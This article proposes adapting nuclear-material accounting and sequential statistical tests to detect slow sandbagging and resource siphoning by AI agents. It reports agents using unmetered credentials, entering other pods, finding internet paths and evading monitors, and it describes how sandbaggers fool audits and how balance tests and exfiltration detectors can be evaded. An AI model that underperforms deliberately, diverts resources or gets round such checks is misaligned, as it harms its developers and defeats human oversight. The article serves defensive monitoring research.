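# Detecting slow, distributed sabotage by AI agents with sequential accounting tests

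## Why small losses escape task-by-task checks, and how nuclear accounting addresses them

Sequential accounting tests are statistical methods for detecting losses too small to show in any single measurement. An inspector keeps a running record of how much of something there should be and how much there is, then tests whether the differences, taken together, are larger than measurement error can explain. Nuclear engineers have worked on such methods since the 1970s to detect whether someone is slowly removing plutonium or uranium from a plant. The same methods could apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a computer cluster. An agent might do a little harm in each of a thousand tasks, and a reviewer who looked at any one of them would see nothing wrong. Although the mathematics is well established, its use on AI agents is still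 largely a proposal.

### Sandbagging and siphoning

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Siphoning means diverting computing time, money, data or another resource from its assigned use. An overseer can look for either in an AI agent by comparing expected and measured amounts, because sandbagging lowers output and siphoning raises resource use.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 describes "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, in which the model might write buggy or slow code, report fake data, spend needlessly long on experiments, pursue unpromising ideas, or give wrong answers to small questions, such as what is causing a bug. None of this takes much skill, but doing catastrophic damage this way would be difficult because the model would have to do it very often while keeping its errors no more frequent or severe than people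 would expect from its record in other fields. The report has no separate heading for siphoning, but another danger it describes would depend on it. A model that kept an unmonitored instance of itself running on the company's machines would need a steady supply of computing time that nobody had assigned to it.

Both threats grow with the share of the work that agents do. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If agents reduce their effort by 10%, total research effort falls by 0.1% when they do 1% of the research and by 2.6% when they do 26%. The 26% figure rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a sandbagging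 model would be well placed to distort such a measurement.

### One agent and a thousand tasks

Suppose one agent works through a long series of similar tasks. For each task, the overseer estimates what an honest agent would have produced, called the baseline, and subtracts the measured output from it. The difference is the residual, so a loss raises it. Even when the agent is honest, residuals scatter around zero because some tasks turn out harder than expected and others easier. Let σ be the standard deviation of that scatter, and suppose sabotage reduces output by δ = 0.1σ per task. If σ is one hour of work, the agent wastes six minutes on each task.

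A one-sided test raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false alarm on 5% of honest tasks. Sabotage adds 0.1σ to a task's residual, so a sabotaged task triggers the alarm when its random error exceeds 1.545σ, which happens 6.1% of the time. That is only slightly above the 5% rate for honest tasks, so the test can hardly tell the two apart.

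Now let the overseer add up the residuals of n tasks and test the sum. The loss grows in proportion to the number of tasks, to nδ. Random error grows more slowly, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel: for independent errors the variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is σ√n. The threshold for 5% false alarms becomes 1.645σ√n. With sabotage the sum has mean nδ, and the random part of it must make up the rest of the distance to the threshold. In units of σ√n that distance is 1.645 − δ√n/σ. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the chance of exceeding it is:

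> detection probability = Φ(δ√n/σ − 1.645)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. Thus Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1.645) is 0.95, and Φ(−1.545), the value for a single task, is 0.061. For the running example the formula gives:

| Tasks summed (n) | δ√n/σ | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 26% |
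| 271 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 500 | 2.24 | 72% |
| 1,082 | 3.29 | 95% |

An overseer who kept the single-task test and counted its alarms would do worse, because reducing each residual to a yes or a no discards most of the information in it. Over 1,082 tasks, an honest agent sets off about 54 alarms and the saboteur about 66. Chance typically moves the count by about 7 in either direction, so a test on the count with the same 5% false alarm rate detects the sabotage only about half the time.

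Summing losses across tasks detects sabotage only after a delay. By task 1,082 the agent has caused a total loss of 108σ, or 108 hours if σ is an hour. An agent that sabotages more slowly can do more damage before it is detected. At 0.05σ per task, the overseer needs four times as many tasks, about 4,330, to reach the same 95% chance of detection, and by then the total loss has doubled to about 216σ.

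These figures are calculated from the formula rather than measured by observing an agent. They assume that all the error is random. A persistent error, such as a baseline that is always slightly too high, accumulates across tasks exactly as sabotage does instead of averaging out. The figures also assume that the overseer tests once, after a number of tasks fixed in advance. An overseer who wants to test after every task needs a sequential test, which is a rule for deciding after each new observation whether to raise an alarm or keep monitoring.

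### How nuclear plants account for material

A plant that dissolves, purifies or reshapes nuclear material cannot simply count it. Plutonium in solution has no serial number, and it moves through tanks and pipes behind heavy shielding. Accountants of nuclear material therefore draw a boundary around the plant, or around part of it, and measure what crosses the boundary and what lies inside. The result for one period is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

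> MUF = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg, receives 50 kg, ships 48 kg and finds 101.6 kg at the end. It should hold 102 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.4 kg.

If every measurement were perfect, the MUF of a plant with no theft would be zero. In practice it never is, because every term in the equation carries measurement error, which passes into the balance (Smith, Stirpe and Shipley, 1980, *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*). MUF may also reflect material that is still in the process but that nobody has measured (Kikuchi, 2017, *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*). So a positive MUF does not prove theft. It means little unless it is large relative to its own uncertainty, and in a big plant that uncertainty can hide a significant quantity.

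Smith and colleagues distinguish two patterns of theft. An abrupt loss is one relatively large removal, and a single balance may be enough to reveal it. A protracted loss is a series of removals, each too small for a single balance to reveal. They say this pattern is usually harder to find, and the evidence of it lies in the whole sequence of balances. That sequence can grow quickly, since an accounting area that closes its balance every eight-hour shift produces 84 balances in a month.

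The article's worked example shows the strengths and limits of summing balances. It simulates a loss of 25 g during each balance period. The first ten balances ranged from −109 g to 76 g, and two of them suggested that the area had gained material. Their sum was 152 g, with a standard deviation of 100 g. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate was 165 g, so the test raised no alarm, although 250 g had been removed. The formula above gives this test a detection probability of Φ(250/100 − 1.645), or 80%, which agrees with the figure in the article. This example was therefore among the 20% of cases in which the test misses such a loss. Two balances later, the sum was 271 g against a true loss of 300 g, and a sequential test on the same record raised the alarm.

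Operators used to shut a plant down and clean it out to take stock, which limited how often they could draw a balance. Los Alamos proposed instead to divide the plant into small areas and to measure or estimate the contents of each while the process ran. Smaller areas hold less material, so the errors are smaller in absolute terms, and a thief who wants to stay within them must steal many times and risk discovery each time. The Los Alamos design was for a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that was not yet operating, and its performance figures came from computer simulation. Later evidence from operating plants is stronger. Kikuchi reports that several Japanese plants that handle plutonium in bulk use near-real-time accounting, a system of frequent balances on the same principle. At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, long-term monitoring of the differences between shippers'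 and receivers' measurements revealed a leak of plutonium solution. This is good evidence that a running record can expose a real loss, though a thief, unlike a leak, would try to avoid detection.

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months, tens of grams at a time. By the usual account, the plant's rules let staff write off a few per cent of the uranium as irrecoverable waste, and Smirnov worked carefully enough to waste less than that and kept the difference. The plant's accounting did not detect the theft. Police caught him by chance while he was with neighbours they suspected of an unrelated theft.

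Luch allowed for a loss of a few per cent in each batch, so a thief could steal over a long period by staying below that threshold every time. Adding up the batches would not have been enough to catch Smirnov, because his total losses also stayed within the allowed percentage. A sound estimate of how much uranium his process really lost would have exposed him. Anyone who lets an AI agent waste up to, say, 10% of its computing budget on failed runs without investigating gives it a similar allowance.

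Kikuchi's argument for accounting also applies to AI agents. To guard against insiders, nuclear plants use security clearances and the two-person rule, under which staff in sensitive areas watch one another. Kikuchi doubts that these measures are enough, since anyone with access might betray the plant under pressure, for instance if terrorists held their family hostage. He therefore wants a quantitative check that does not depend on judging people. An AI agent working inside a company is also an insider, because it has legitimate access and its overseers cannot be sure of its motives.

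The parallel with nuclear accounting is closer for siphoning than for sandbagging. Something like the balance equation applies to computing time and money, since every hour or dollar the company provides must end up in an assigned job, in an idle balance or somewhere else. No such equation applies to effort, and the overseer can't measure how well an agent could have done. To test for sandbagging, the overseer therefore has to estimate the expected amount, and the quality of the test depends on that estimate.

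### Accounting when the reasoning is hard to read

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it, which has given reviewers of AI agents an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, judged that existing oversight techniques, including this one, largely work well. It added that they depend on features of today's systems, such as reasoning in text, that may not last, and it identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. Its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that some of this was happening. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent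 models also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

In its risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that low-level sandbagging is simple enough that it probably needs no written reasoning, and that the results may look like innocent errors. If a reviewer finds one planted backdoor, people will search for others, and Anthropic expects that catching even a small share of such attempts would be enough. But a reviewer learns almost nothing from finding one ordinary-looking bug. An accounting test can work without distinguishing deliberate bugs from innocent ones, provided it has trustworthy measurements of what the agent produced and consumed, and a baseline to compare them with.

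Anthropic argues that the gap may not matter much because it expects sandbagging to become easier to discover as it becomes more dangerous. In its view, rare and mild sandbagging might escape notice but would do little harm, while sandbagging bad enough to spoil its safety research would be obvious to researchers, who pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. This is reasonable when results vary little. If σ is a tenth of a task's value, losing 0.1σ per task is a loss of 1%, which few companies would miss. But research is much less predictable. Where the outcome of an honest task varies by as much as its average value, 0.1σ is a tenth of everything the agent produces, yet it is just as invisible in any single task, so informal attention is weakest where results vary most.

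In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of that month still claims that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging is "likely to be mitigated", at least where the misalignment behind it is already known or appears only in particular contexts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds this overconfident. He agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably be noticed over time, and that the effects are unlikely to be a serious problem yet. He is less hopeful about poor work caused by a model's lack of motivation, which he thinks clearly exists to some extent. An accounting test would register a shortfall from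 either cause but could not distinguish between them.

No AI developer is publicly known to run accounts of this kind, although one may do so privately. In its February report, Anthropic considered a related check, which was whether Claude does worse on some parts of the company's research than on others. It was not confident that this would detect sandbagging, because research areas differ so much in difficulty and in the infrastructure they use, so it relied on less direct evidence. For computing time, it relied on the many employees whose work might lead them to notice unwanted use of its chips, and it rated that safeguard as weak. Computing time is easier to account for than research performance because machines can meter it. For research, the differences Anthropic cites make it hard to estimate a baseline, and a longer record does not remove that difficulty.

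## Deciding what to count and how much loss matters

An overseer can balance accounts for money, time on GPUs (the processors that run AI models), tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge for the use of a model), and bytes sent out over a network connection. The quality of an agent's work obeys no balance equation, so sandbagging needs a different kind of account from siphoning. For both, the overseer must decide how large a loss is worth detecting.

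### Boundaries, meters and periods

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear plants to check that states do not divert their material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) requires that, for any accounting area, it be possible to determine the quantity in each transfer across the boundary and, when necessary, the stock inside. Smith and colleagues explain that the Los Alamos designers placed boundaries according to the logic of the process and the possibility of closing a balance, and disregarded geography and custody. For an AI agent, this means drawing the boundary around everything the agent can reach, regardless of which budget funds it.

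Accounting that covers only what is charged to the budget can miss other resources an agent is able to use. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which AI agents carry out AI research with limited resources. The experimenters billed the agent's own model separately from the research budget, but left the credentials for it in the agent's workspace. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 found them. It wrote scripts to check its balance before and after each request, sent requests to about 14 models, and confirmed that the balance did not change. By the time the experimenters stopped the run, it had made 15 successful requests and used about 102,000 tokens, worth six cents. An audit of the research budget would have found no discrepancy. A monitoring agent reading the run in real time caught the breach.

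The overseer should first list every credential, payment method and machine that the agent could use, then meter or block each one. The IAEA recommends physical containment and surveillance to help ensure that flow measurements are complete. The equivalent for a computer cluster is a firewall that forces all traffic through one metered gateway.

The overseer also needs to check neighbouring accounts, because an agent's work can be recorded in someone else's. OpenAI describes a minor incident in which a model noticed that a resource it expected had disappeared. The model then logged into the same user's other live computing pods (separate workspaces on a shared cluster) and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter other employees' pods. It had no good reason to do either. If it had run work in a colleague's pod, the hours would have appeared in the colleague's account. Nuclear inspectors call a related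 trick borrowing, in which a plant covers a gap by bringing in material from another plant during an inspection. They counter it by inspecting both plants at about the same time. An overseer can similarly close the books on all the accounts in a cluster at the same moment.

Small accounts show where a loss occurred, but they are worse at revealing a loss spread across many of them. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* that when a thief takes a little from many tanks over many periods, a test on the balance for the whole area can have a better chance of detecting the loss than separate tests on each tank. A company would benefit from keeping an account for each project and another for the whole cluster.

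The slowest measurement limits how often anyone can close a full balance. In *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues (2015) report that the H-Canyon plant in South Carolina takes stock every two months. Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant, does so once a year, with an interim balance every month. Rokkasho's plutonium product tank takes five days to cycle and the laboratory needs more time after that, so Cipiti and colleagues think interim balances more often than every ten days are unlikely. For AI agents, the delay may come from a cloud provider's monthly invoice or a long job still running when the week ends.

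Frequent balances give earlier warning of an abrupt loss, but they do not by themselves make a protracted loss easier to detect. A thief can also exploit fixed periods by splitting a loss across two of them. Burr and colleagues consider a plant that tests once a year and has a 95% chance of detecting a certain loss within that year. If the thief takes the same total from month 7 to month 18, half falls in each year. Each annual test has only a 50% chance of detecting its half, and the chance that at least one raises an alarm is 75%. An overseer can balance the accounts every week but should carry the evidence forward from one week to the next.

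### One week of GPU-hours

Suppose a company gives its agents a cluster of about 595 GPUs, which supplies 100,000 GPU-hours in a week. The week's account might look like this:

| Entry | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Allotted | 100,000 |
| Logged to approved jobs | 94,900 |
| Metered idle | 4,850 |
| Unaccounted for | 250 |

The account has no opening or closing stock, because nobody can store a GPU-hour. An account for money or prepaid tokens would need both, since an unspent balance carries over.

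The idle hours must be metered, because if the bookkeeper calculates them by subtracting the logged hours from the allotment, the account balances to zero every week, whatever the agents do. Operators of nuclear plants face the same temptation with material that is hard to measure inside the process. Burr and colleagues note that some fill in part of that stock with engineering estimates or past differences.

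The missing 250 hours are 0.25% of the allotment, or about one and a half GPUs running all week. Some of the loss could have innocent causes. A job may crash before it writes its last log entry, or hold a GPU for several minutes while it starts. Whether such causes can explain all 250 hours depends on the meters' error, which has to come from the error budget.

The IAEA accounts for countable items differently from bulk material. Fuel assemblies are items, so their material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem to investigate. A nonzero difference is normal for bulk material such as powders and solutions. GPU-hours resemble bulk material. Money and billed tokens are closer to items, because a missing $40 that late invoices don't explain is a mistake or a theft.

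Bytes are a special case because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory of the files won't reveal the theft. The overseer has to rely on the exit meter and compare the number of bytes that left with the number in approved transfers.

The GPU ledger's largest weakness is that it doesn't check how the 94,900 approved hours were used. A job approved to train one model could spend part of its time on something else without changing the ledger's totals. If this happened to 1% of the approved hours, the company would lose 949 GPU-hours, nearly four times the amount the ledger shows as missing. Cipiti and colleagues describe the nuclear counterpart, substitution, in which a thief replaces the stolen material with an equal volume or mass of something else. A balance of total volume may not detect this, even with instruments accurate to 0.1%, so they propose adding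 spectrometers that monitor the plutonium concentration in the liquid.

To do the same for computing jobs, the overseer has to examine what a job did as well as how long it ran. One check is to compare its hours with the hours an honest job of that kind would need. The overseer has to predict the honest job's hours, since they can't be calculated from a balance equation.

### Work quality and the missing conservation law

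Nuclear engineers also make comparisons of this kind. In what they call process monitoring, they use the plant's routine readings of temperature, density, flow and so on to judge whether it is running as it should. Burr and colleagues give one definition that covers both this and ordinary accounting:

> residual = measurement − prediction

In a material balance, the prediction is zero because mass is conserved. In process monitoring, the prediction comes from an engineering model or past data. For an agent's output, the overseer reverses the sign so that a shortfall is positive.

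Burr and colleagues give an example from the first stage of reprocessing, in which acid dissolves chopped-up fuel and leaves the metal casings as waste. An operator who wanted to steal plutonium could use the wrong acid concentration so that some plutonium stayed in the casings. To check for this, the plant could measure the plutonium in each batch of casings and compare it with the amount a model predicts from the acid, temperature and cycle length. Burr and colleagues assume that this check is feasible. The plants they describe measured the casings but did not compare the results with a model, and they tested their statistical methods on simulated data.

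The baseline for an agent's work is a similar prediction of a score, a speed or an error rate. The arithmetic is the same as in a material balance, but the result is weaker evidence.

An honest plant's material balance has a true residual of zero, whatever anyone believes about how the plant works, but an honest agent's residual against a model is zero on average only if the model is right. Cipiti and colleagues doubt that models of chemical separation will get below an uncertainty of 3–5%, even though the chemistry is well studied. They consider this good enough where a vessel holds little plutonium. An overseer of research agents would be applying a model to all of the agents' output, without a comparable theory to base it on.

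Past data can also contain the loss that the test is meant to find. Burr and colleagues state that the approach assumes a history free of diversion. A material balance still shows a loss if a thief has been stealing since the plant opened. But if an agent has sandbagged since its first task and the overseer bases its expectations on that record, the residuals will average zero indefinitely.

A model may even hide sabotage by predicting its effects. If the operator weakens the acid and the plant feeds the true acid strength into the model, the model predicts more plutonium in the casings, the measurement matches, and the residual stays small. Similarly, an agent could hide sabotage by causing experiments to fail if the baseline treats failed experiments as a sign that the task was hard. The overseer should therefore leave anything the agent can influence out of the prediction, or monitor it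 separately.

Finally, a measurement may only stand in for the quantity that matters. Plants often infer the amount of plutonium in a tank from the volume and density of the solution, which Burr and colleagues call a pseudo-measurement. A thief could remove solution and replace it with another liquid of the right density. The number of tests a program passes similarly stands in for its quality, and an agent could write code that passes them all but is slow or fails in cases the tests do not cover.

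When a material balance raises an alarm, investigators can look for the missing material, but when work falls short in quality, they have only the work itself and the model's estimate of how good it should have been.

### Significant quantities and timeliness

Before an overseer can judge any of these accounts, someone has to decide how much loss matters. The IAEA bases its threshold on the harm the lost material could do. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

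The agency did not choose these amounts to suit its instruments. Burr and colleagues consider a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.3%, or 24 kg. For the annual test to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss with a 5% false alarm rate, the loss must be about 3.3 times that error, or 79 kg, which is about ten significant quantities. (The article prints 92 kg, which does not follow from its own figures.) Such a plant can't meet the goal by accounting alone, so it needs other safeguards, such as process monitoring. An AI developer should also set its goal before it looks at what its meters can detect. Otherwise it will be tempted to call a loss insignificant because it can't detect it.

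The IAEA uses conversion time to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a loss. Conversion time is how long it would take to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that the necessary factories already exist. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

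Its inspection goal for a plant covers both the loss of a significant quantity over a whole balance period and an abrupt loss of that amount during the year. A thief who took 8 kg evenly over three annual periods would stay below that amount in each, so a developer worried about patient agents should also set a goal for a longer period.

A goal must also specify the probabilities of false alarm and detection. The IAEA usually sets a low false alarm probability for its accounting tests, such as 1%. When inspectors choose how many items to check, they commonly aim for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case.

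### What would be a significant loss for an AI developer?

No AI developer appears to have published an equivalent of the 8 kg figure. For some resources, a developer could base one on what an agent could do with them.

Computing time has a fairly natural threshold once the developer has specified the danger. An unmonitored copy of a model that needs eight GPUs around the clock would use 1,344 GPU-hours a week. The 250 missing hours in the ledger could not support it, but 1.4% of the approved hours could. A training run gives a less definite threshold, because runs differ so much in size. At 250 hours a week, an agent would need about 38 years to complete a run of 500,000 GPU-hours, but only four weeks for one of 1,000.

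With a threshold of 1,344 hours, the developer can also work out how many approved jobs to inspect. IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is:

> n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the loss, and D is the number of items that a thief would have to falsify completely to obtain the significant quantity. If the 94,900 approved hours consist of 1,000 jobs of equal size, an agent would have to divert 15 whole jobs to obtain 1,344 hours. Rounding up, reviewers need to inspect 15 jobs for a 20% chance of picking at least one diverted job, 46 for a 50% chance and 143 for a 90% chance. This assumes that they recognise a diverted job. If the agent took 1.4% of every job instead, every job in the sample would be affected, but a reviewer would probably not notice.

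A sum of money has no natural threshold, but the overseer can base one on what the money would buy. Eight GPUs cost about $2,700 a week at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Setting a limit below that is a business judgement of the kind that companies already make about fraud. The six cents in the *RSIGym* case would fall below any sensible limit, but the agent had found an unmetered route, and the overseer should close such a route however little has passed through it.

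The developer can only use its judgement to decide how much delay to safety research matters. To delay a year's work by one month, sabotage must remove about 8% of the total output. If agents do 26% of the research, the share that Anthropic estimated for its own work in August 2026, sabotage would have to remove 32% of their output to cause that delay. If they did 90% of it, a loss of 9% would be enough. This calculation treats all research as equally important, but an agent that held back on one critical project might cause the same delay with a much smaller total loss. How much a one-month delay matters depends on how fast AI capabilities advance in the meantime.

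Once the developer has chosen a loss threshold, it can check whether its test is good enough. Suppose the developer in the running example, where σ is one hour, decides that a total loss of 50 hours matters. The agent reaches that total at task 500, when the test on the sum has a 72% chance of detecting it. If the goal was 95%, the developer needs a more accurate baseline or another safeguard.

### Limits on outbound data

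A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, offer the most natural threshold because their size in bytes is known exactly. Anyone who obtains a complete copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A thief needs almost no conversion time, so the overseer must detect the theft before the last bytes leave.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it announced preliminary limits on the rate at which data could leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. It said it expected the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. Setting the limits also forced the company to learn how data was flowing out of its systems, which any accounting of outbound data requires. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits, and no other leading developer appears to have published one.

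A rough figure is easy to derive:

> highest safe rate = size of the weights / (compression factor × detection time)

For weights of one terabyte and a detection time of 30 days, unexplained traffic must stay below about 390 kilobytes a second. If a thief can compress the weights to a tenth of their size, the limit falls to about 39 kilobytes a second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this threat and discusses two defences: making weights harder to compress and limiting outbound data.

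OpenAI has chosen a limit of zero for some of its work. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the company stopped giving frontier models internet access during training after a series of incidents. Any byte that reaches the internet from such an environment is then a discrepancy. Outgoing traffic still needs to be measured, because the barriers may have gaps. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026), the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found new paths to the internet.

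A model that serves customers must be online, and its ordinary answers can carry stolen data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a compromised server that hides information in its choice of words, and derives upper bounds on how much information could escape when a verifier checks the answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, used four models to test a detector that combines evidence of such leaks from many answers. On one model it caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every trial, but on another it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

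At that second rate, a server producing 10,000 tokens a second would need more than 800 years to leak a terabyte, but less than a second to leak a 256-bit encryption key, which would take about 8,400 tokens. A limit that protects the weights may therefore not protect a key or a password, so the developer has to set a separate threshold for small secrets.

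## Estimating what an honest agent would have done

No balance equation applies to the quality of work, so an overseer looking for sandbagging has to estimate the baseline, meaning how well an honest agent would have done. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of AI models, where the ability that sandbagging hides may be unknown. The estimate can come from the agent's own record, other models, tasks with known answers, a copy of the agent after further training, or human experts.

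### The agent's own record

The easiest baseline to obtain is the agent's average over past tasks, because the records already exist. They also come from the same agent doing the same kind of work. The average is a reliable baseline if the agent was honest during those tasks and the work has not changed since.

If an agent has sandbagged since its first task, a baseline estimated from its record already includes the sabotage, so its later residuals average zero. A longer record doesn't correct the baseline and makes the overseer more confident in it. If the agent sabotaged only some of the reference tasks, the test still works but needs more tasks to detect the sabotage. When sabotage lowers performance by δ per task and the agent sabotaged a fraction f of the reference tasks, the average residual shrinks to (1 − f)δ, and detection takes 1/(1 − f)² times as many tasks. In the running example,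 sabotage of half the reference tasks raises the number needed from 1,082 to about 4,330.

An overseer can also contaminate a clean baseline by updating it. Suppose the baseline is always the average of the last 100 tasks, and a previously honest agent starts to take 0.1σ from each task. After 50 tasks the baseline has fallen by half of that loss, and after 100 tasks by all of it. The sum of the residuals levels off at an expected 5σ, with a standard deviation of about 8σ. A test with a 5% false alarm rate then has a 15% chance of detecting the sabotage, however long the sabotage continues. The overseer should therefore fix the baseline before the period under test and change it only for a documented reason, such as a new kind of work.

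*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a contaminated baseline in a setting where nobody suspected sabotage. Three models each held thirty dialogues of 100 turns, in which they tracked quantities such as a budget or a warehouse's stock and answered a question with an exact answer at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even in the dialogues whose questions never became harder, which Şenol had planned to use to define normal behaviour and set the alarm thresholds. Because the decline began at turn 1, before any reference period, most of the detectors that monitored accuracy had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

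The decline became obvious when Şenol compared the dialogues with a second set, in which a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state. On easy questions of constant difficulty, accuracy over turns 21–100 was 82–86% with the summary and 10–14% with the history.

The summary also gave the detectors a clean baseline, but they still did poorly. Şenol made the questions harder partway through 18 dialogues per model and ran CUSUM, a test that adds up shortfalls beyond an allowance and resets to zero whenever the total would go negative. Within 33 turns of a change, it detected 6 of the 18 drifting dialogues for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B, partly because the design prevented any alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A version that compared each answer with turns 1–30 detected 14 of 18 for Llama-3 70B but raised false alarms in 3 of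 the 12 dialogues without a change.

The other part was the shortness of the record. Şenol derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a single test on n answers can detect:

> smallest detectable fall = (z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / √n

Here z₁ and z₂ are the normal-distribution values for the chosen false alarm rate and detection probability. σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the fall, each equal to √(p(1 − p)) for accuracy p. Starting from 80% accuracy, with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest fall that twenty answers can reveal is 24 percentage points. Pooling 18 dialogues reduces this to 5 points.

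### Other models on the same tasks

A second model that repeats the agent's tasks gives a baseline that does not depend on the agent's history. Comparing the two models on the same tasks also cancels some of the variation in difficulty. Repeating everything might double the computing bill, so an overseer would probably repeat only a sample. This baseline is imperfect because two honest models differ in ability, by amounts that vary from task to task.

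*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) showed how badly this can mislead people. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a hidden cue. A blue team had to find the sandbaggers and could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged all three honest models and judged only Cedar, a sandbagger, fit to deploy.

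The red team trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate the small model that the blue team used for comparison. Cedar's mistakes therefore looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, and nobody found anything suspicious in its transcripts. The blue team also misjudged Yew, an honest model made by padding a copy of the small model with layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%.

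Changing the prompts did not help, because some honest models improved more than Cedar did. The most promising method in this phase was a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's activations for signs of deception. It gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but the red team had taught an honest model to overuse double negatives, which also set off the probe. The blue team did not trust the probe enough to rely on it.

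A large pool of models allows a finer comparison. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used the answers of up to 192 models to estimate how hard each test item is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. This let them flag a model that failed easy items while passing hard ones, even if its total score looked normal. They set the cutoff to flag 10% of honest models. When they prompted models to hold back on one category of item, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, the method caught 90% and 97% of runs respectively. When the models held back on everything, it caught 35%, because their answers looked like those of a model with a different level of ability. The benchmark measured refusal of harmful requests, so "holding back" meant acting more cautiously than usual, and the study did not test whether the method detects deliberately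 poor work.

### Tasks with known answers

An overseer can mix problems that someone trustworthy has already solved into the agent's normal work. Scoring the agent's answers takes little effort, but somebody has to write the problems, and the agent spends time on work that nobody needs. The overseer also still doesn't know how many of the problems an honest agent would get right.

Multiple-choice questions seem to offer a way round this. On questions with ten options, an agent that knows nothing scores 10% on average by guessing. If it scores well below that, it has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss.

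Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small models, telling each to underperform on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction and kept their original answers to 61–89% of the questions. Both could avoid right answers, since their scores fell as low as 2.4% when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option. The third model, Llama-3-8B, obeyed, but it shifted its answers towards the options labelled E and F with little regard for their content.

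In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the answer options to see whether Llama-3-8B, when prompted to sandbag, chose by letter or by content. It chose E about half the time in either order. Its accuracy was 72% when the right answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly. The planned question-by-question test gave an ambiguous result, so the evidence comes from the overall distribution of answers. That distribution might reveal this kind of sandbagging, but Cacioli does not know how often honest models under pressure would produce a similar one.

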